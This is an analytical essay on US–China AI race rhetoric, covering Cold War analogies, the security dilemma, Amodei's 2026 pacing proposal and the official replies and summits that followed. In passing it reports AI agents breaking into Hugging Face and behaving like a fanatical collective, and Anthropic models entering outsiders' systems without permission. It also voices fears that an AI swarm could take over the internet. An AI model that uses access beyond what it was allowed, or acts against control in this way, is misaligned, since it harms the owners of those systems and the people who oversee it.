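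Americans today should therefore consider that a rival's boasts may be bluffs. In September 2025 Huawei announced a computing cluster that would contain more than 520,000 of its new AI chips. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* argues that China can't make enough of the advanced memory that such chips need, and that China has been asking Washington to relax its controls on that memory. China may have wanted to look self-sufficient before trade talks so that Washington would conclude that its controls had failed and offer better chips. This is speculation, but it fits Beijing's interests. The effect would differ from that of Khrushchev's bluff, which led America to build more missiles.

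### A suspicion that proved right

The opposite mistake is to trust a rival that is cheating. The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons from 1975. By then Moscow had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed them. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

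In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident and said so publicly the following year. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up germ weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. That looks like an honest error, since he had no access to the city. In 1989 a senior scientist defected to Britain and described the Soviet germ weapons programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk to map where the victims had been. Its results, published in 1994, showed that almost all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

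Those who distrusted Moscow were right, even though a hostile government had reasons to accuse it. Showing that someone benefits from a claim is therefore not enough to refute it.

They were wrong about some things, however. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" to its allies in South-East Asia. Meselson and others found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen in bee droppings, and most scientists came to doubt the charge. The Soviets made a similar mistake about America. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had really ended the American programme. This belief helped them feel that they were only keeping up with the Americans.

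The Soviet germ weapons programme is better evidence that a state may break its word than that it doesn't see the danger. Soviet scientists knew how dangerous smallpox was. America suspected the programme existed but did not restart its own, and it turned out not to need one. Hawks can fairly answer that nuclear weapons protected America from a Soviet germ attack, and that there may be no comparable protection against a rival's superintelligence.

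### The hawks' case

People who distrust Beijing have a serious argument that starts with secrecy and doesn't depend on anyone in Washington exaggerating. China has no free press, no opposition party to hold hearings and no protection for an engineer who reveals a state secret. In the Soviet Union, more than a decade passed between the start of Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program, and the first defector who described it in detail. On this view, finding no evidence of a secret Chinese project should reassure outsiders only slightly.

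Hawks also point out that Chinese laboratories are not independent. If the Communist Party decided to race, a company's safety commitments would not stop it. Companies must allow Party branches to operate inside them, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. State-backed investors hold small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with a say in how they are run. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese authorities have told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they might disclose secrets or be detained. They also attribute a one-trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics to the government, though the state-owned Bank of China announced it.

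Hawks also reject the claim that Beijing has lost interest in AGI. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, agreed that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society but disputed that it had turned away from AGI. Hawks can also cite the Swiss talks, where Chinese officials had a chance to discuss runaway AI in private and changed the subject. Carnegie Endowment researchers, who favour dialogue, conceded when writing about these talks that scepticism about it was appropriate. Even if Xi sincerely fears losing control of AI today, he or his successor could take a different view later, and his earlier statements would not restore a lead that another country had given up.

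Finally, hawks argue that wrongly trusting China would be worse than wrongly distrusting it. If America distrusts a China that was willing to slow down, it wastes money and misses an agreement, but if it trusts a China that was secretly racing, it may lose its independence for good. They conclude that a prudent government should lean towards distrust even when the evidence is balanced.

Secrecy is a good reason to be uncertain, including about whether China is racing at all. Hawks sometimes treat a lack of evidence as evidence that it is, and then nothing China did could prove them wrong. How much a state can hide also depends on the technology. Germ weapons were nearly the hardest to detect, because a small laboratory can make them and a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons plant. Missile launch sites were much easier to detect, and satellites settled the question of the missile gap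 about a year after taking their first successful photographs. Frontier AI lies between the two. Satellites can photograph a giant data centre and its power lines, but the images don't show what is being trained there.

Party control helps the hawks' case less than they think, because it makes a company's promises less reliable but a government's promises easier to enforce. In November 2020 Beijing blocked the finance company Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do that could also stop a training run. So the hawks should question what Beijing wants, since there is little doubt that its companies would obey.

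The Swiss talks are real evidence, but they took place before TC260's first framework, and Chinese documents have become more specific since. Hawks who think the documents are for show should say what evidence they would accept, as the sceptics have done about a state race.

The argument about the consequences of each mistake holds only under certain assumptions. In the worked example with K at 1,000, wrongly trusting a rival that races loses 9.4 points, while wrongly distrusting a careful rival loses 41. Distrust is the worse mistake there because it starts an unnecessary race. But the example counts a safe defeat as zero. If defeat instead counts as a loss of 100 points, wrongly trusting loses 36.4 points and wrongly distrusting loses 11.6, and the hawks are right. Much of their case therefore depends on how bad they think a world dominated by China would be, and better information about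 what Chinese officials believe would not settle that.

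## How the claim can make itself true: September to December 2026

Washington and Beijing are each estimating how likely the other is to race, and Beijing's evidence includes what Americans say in public. When an American official announces that America must race because China will never slow down, Beijing learns what America intends to do.

Political scientists call the underlying problem the *security dilemma*, a term John Herz coined in 1950. Steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Even if neither wants a conflict, each arms because it cannot be sure of the other, then takes the other's arming as proof that it was right to worry. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Both conditions apply to advanced AI. A model that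 finds flaws in software can help a government patch its own systems or break into someone else's, and anyone who accepts the dominance doctrine thinks the first to reach superintelligence can disarm everybody else.

Talk can start the same process. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. He called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

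The earlier worked example shows how little this can take. With K at 1,000, a country should race only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70% chance that America will race, and so plans to be careful. Then senior Americans declare that they must race because China will. If a government set on racing would say this 90% of the time and a cautious one 45% of the time, Beijing's estimate rises to 82%, so it should now race. American analysts see China speed up and conclude that the officials were right.

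But perhaps a cautious American government would talk this way 80 times out of 100, because promising to beat China wins votes. Then Beijing's estimate rises only to 72%, and Beijing stays careful. The numbers are invented, but they show that the talk does harm only if Beijing treats it as a guide to what America will do. The exchange that began in September 2026 gives some idea of whether Beijing does.

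### Amodei's proposal and its ceiling

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its timeline of that week with this event. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for safety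 researchers to learn much from them. But he wrote that spending an extra year or two on making models safe could now greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

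Amodei also argued that if the democracies acted alone, American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the passage at length. If American companies slowed by more, he wrote, the Chinese projects would pull ahead, take risks with misaligned AI that American companies are "carefully preventing", and could dominate democracies militarily if they got away with it. To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

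Amodei predicted here that Chinese developers would take risks that careful ones avoid. This could be either the belief claim or the priority claim, because he did not say whether they fail to see the danger or see it and go ahead anyway. His worry about verifying compliance is a mild form of the reliability claim. He did not make the strict refusal claim, since he thought China might cooperate. In January, by contrast, he had written of authoritarian countries that "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop".

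Shultz objects that Amodei had no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. The objection is fair if Amodei was describing beliefs, because Xi and China's safety framework have both warned of losing control. Amodei's sentence is easier to defend as a prediction about conduct, given how little Chinese laboratories publish about testing. The part of his sentence about American companies is weaker. Three days before the essay, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models got into outsiders' systems without permission, and Amodei admitted in the essay that such incidents had happened across the industry.

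The ceiling matters because the American lead is short. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at roughly two to three months. In May, the Commerce Department put DeepSeek about eight months behind. If American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, they gain two to eight months, but Amodei wanted a year or two. Either the lead must grow or China must slow down too. Anthropic's May paper had described a lead of 12 to 24 months as possible if America and its allies tightened their controls. But the two routes conflict, because Beijing would be both the target of the controls and the partner in the slowdown.

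Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei seems to want. Americans see a large lead as a safety margin, but Chinese leaders could see it as a reason to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already criticised Amodei for never mentioning the security dilemma and argued that his hostility towards China makes one more likely.

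### The American replies

Trump answered the next day that America was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that he also said the scenarios raised by AI's critics, whom he called "very negative forces", would not happen. Speaker Johnson said the same day that Congress would not lead the way on regulating AI safety. He accepted that the country needed guardrails to keep AI from running out of control, but warned that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Two days later he added that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that laboratories should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

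Amodei had written that he agreed with Bessent about the grave danger of a Chinese lead. From that shared premise, he concluded that America should spend its lead on safety and then bargain for more time, while the administration concluded that America should keep its lead. None of the three politicians took up the idea of slowing down together with China.

Some commentators sided with the president. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wrote that Trump's instincts about technology are often correct. The charge in the headline has some merit, since a company that slows down by the length of its lead ends up with no lead. But Beijing did not go on to welcome the plan, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a gift.

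### Beijing's replies, and who gave them

The state-run Global Times responded first. Its "Cold War playbook" editorial of 13 September accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of the global governance of AI, although the last of his three steps was to bring China in. The paper also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times. This argument may have been only rhetorical, but it would be odd for a state-run newspaper to make it if the government thought loss of control was a fantasy.

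Reports disagree about which ministry then answered for the government. Stan (2026), citing the Global Times in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Castillo and Chan, writing for the Associated Press, report a different reply from the Foreign Ministry.

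The official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, confirms the Associated Press version. A Reuters reporter asked the question and Guo answered it. In a related dispute, American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, and the Commerce Ministry had called the charge groundless and accused America of seeking a monopoly in AI. The ministry's remark about hegemony may have been about that dispute alone or about both.

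In a three-sentence answer, Guo said that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity, that all parties should jointly promote its open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" will only hamper good global governance. Guo did not mention Amodei, chips or a slower pace. The reporter had mentioned the call to slow down and the warning about a Chinese advantage, but not Amodei's wish for Chinese cooperation. Framework 3.0, released the same day, gave a fuller account of Beijing's view of the danger itself.

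Guo's language was also not new. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reported that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said on 5 June that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation".

### How each side used the other's words

Chinese commentators took up the American replies within a day. Chen's article in the Global Times quoted Trump and Johnson, as well as Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, who said that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". Xin was making the priority claim about America, and Trump's and Johnson's words support it reasonably well.

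Two days later, in the same newspaper, Qi compared Johnson's and Bessent's remarks with Amodei's essay and cited experts who saw no real difference between them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants only its competitors to do so. Americans say almost the same thing about China. Ma was at least partly wrong, since Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks that autumn. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, accused Americans of mirror-imaging, or assuming that others "will do to them what they would do to others".

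The experts in Qi's article saw both the call to slow down and the refusal to slow down as attempts to contain China. If both are evidence of containment, no American statement could be evidence against it.

Stan noticed that the Chinese reply treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, on the same weekend that the White House was rejecting the post. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, gave a reason for this. He said that once people describe AI as the technology that will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

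On the other side, at least one news report presented Guo's three sentences as rejecting any slowdown, much as headlines later did with Gao Wen's remarks in Hong Kong.

| Reply | Whom it is evidence about | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 13 September: critics' scenarios will not happen; keep the lead | The president | Belief claim and priority claim |
| Johnson, 13 and 15 September: guardrails, but no moratorium | Congressional leadership | Priority claim; refusal to slow down alone |
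| Bessent, mid-September: accountability, but stay ahead | The administration | Priority claim |
| Global Times editorial, 13 September | State media | Refusal of Amodei's terms; slightly against the belief claim |
| Guo, 14 September | The Chinese government | None of the four |
| Ma, 16 September: no company will slow down | American companies, as a Chinese analyst sees them | Nothing about China |

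None of these replies supports the strict refusal claim, because neither government had offered the other a joint limit to refuse. The reliability claim hardly came up.

### Two summits

The exchange did not spoil the summit that followed. When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

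Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits" and put the next round in November. When the notice appeared, officials had already met once that month. The American record is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the meetings a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, by the White House's account, the two leaders had agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's notice kept the old term and mentioned no such agreement.

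At the same time, the White House announced coal purchases and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a reprint from The Manila Times, said the visit was marked "more by pomp than substance". It contrasted Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control.

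Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had listed as their next meeting. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had used in Shanghai in July. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

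| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | In writing, from both governments |
| Incident channel (September) | In writing, from both governments |
| The term "super intelligence" (September) | The White House's account only |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks, without details |
| AI "always under human control" (November) | China's account |
| Humans in all military decisions made with AI (November) | Bessent's remarks only |

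An agreement that one side describes and neither writes down binds neither leader, since either can later deny it without penalty. The written promises to talk about risks and report accidents are firmer, but they would not slow anyone down. In August, the think tank IFP had advised Washington to go further and use its AI dialogue with China to draft guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. Neither government has announced anything like that.

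### Would it have happened anyway?

Alternatively, rhetoric may have made little difference in these months, because interests and relative strength had already determined what everyone would say. A country that is ahead wants to keep its lead, and one that is short of chips objects to chip controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

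The dates favour this reading. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, who works on policy for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Amodei's essay made the same demand nine months later. Anthropic had also repeated it in May, urging America not to make it easier for the Party to catch up. Beijing, too, had taken its position before the essay. On 30 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set conditions for any "substantive" talks. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), America had to prove that its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Trump and Johnson answered Amodei before the Foreign Ministry commented, so they cannot have been reacting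 to the ministry.

The summit is also consistent with there having been no spiral. The two governments had planned their September talks on frontier risks before the essay appeared, and they went ahead with them. If that week's statements had set off a spiral, the talks would have been easy to cancel, as Beijing cancelled its arms control talks in 2024.

China's interests alone do not explain why its state media attacked the plan, however. China is behind, so it stood to gain if American companies slowed down by the length of their lead while its own carried on, and it could at least have kept quiet. The likeliest reason for the attack is that the offer came with tighter chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put Beijing's side as a question: if America wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look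 like?" Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that tying the two together has made China reluctant to discuss either, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

That is a security dilemma, but the proposed controls drove it more than the words did. Beijing would probably still have objected if Amodei had asked for the same controls politely. The response might have been different if he had proposed pacing without them, though the Hong Kong panellists had other reasons to dislike a general slowdown. The rivalry also obscured a point of agreement. The CCTV account wanted proof that outsiders audit American companies, and two weeks later Amodei invited outside evaluators into his company. None of the Chinese replies quoted here mentioned his invitation.

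What American officials say sometimes changes what Beijing does, even when it accompanies a concession. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China was meant to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported the next month that senior Chinese officials had found this insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chips. The insult may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wanted to build up its own chipmakers.

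Hawks have a different objection, which Jervis himself took seriously. Firmness causes a spiral only if the rival is mainly afraid. If it is mainly ambitious, reassurance encourages it and tough talk holds it back. September's events cannot show which kind of rival Beijing is, because Washington offered no reassurance for Beijing to respond to.

By November Amodei's tone had softened slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he applauded the incident hotline and wrote that America should "pursue" coordination with China, whereas in September he had wanted governments to attempt it as far as possible. He still wrote that America should maintain its export controls and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

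### What hostile portrayals do to the public

On 24 September Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argued that voters may heed leaders' speeches even if rival leaders ignore them, in a letter published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He cited a study that he said had shown that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. The letter doesn't identify the study or give its sample, method or effect size, so the evidence here rests on Falcucci's summary. He conceded that the study was about the public, not the leaders who make decisions.

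Better-documented evidence on a related question comes from parallel survey experiments that Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran in China and the United States and published in World Politics in 2024. They found signs that ordinary people in both countries reason as the security dilemma predicts. They also found that a popular remedy, getting people to consider the other side's point of view, can backfire when people feel that the other side threatens their identity or goals. If that holds for AI, explaining Beijing's fears to Americans, or Washington's to the Chinese, could harden opinion in some cases.

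Falcucci thought the case for export controls might be sound, and he did not ask Amodei to trust China. He objected to Amodei's emphasis, because a government that calls a country "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" cannot easily persuade its voters to accept an agreement with that country. He preferred the model of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei had also mentioned, in which Washington and Moscow bargained over what both stood to lose.

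Those talks show that the difficulty can be overcome. American leaders had spent a quarter of a century describing the Soviet Union as a mortal threat when President Nixon, who had built his early career on anti-communism, signed the first agreements in Moscow in 1972. The Senate approved the missile defence treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon's reputation probably helped, because few people could accuse him of being soft on Moscow. By that logic, a president who has promised to beat China might find it easier than a dove would to persuade the public to accept an agreement with China, if he wanted one.
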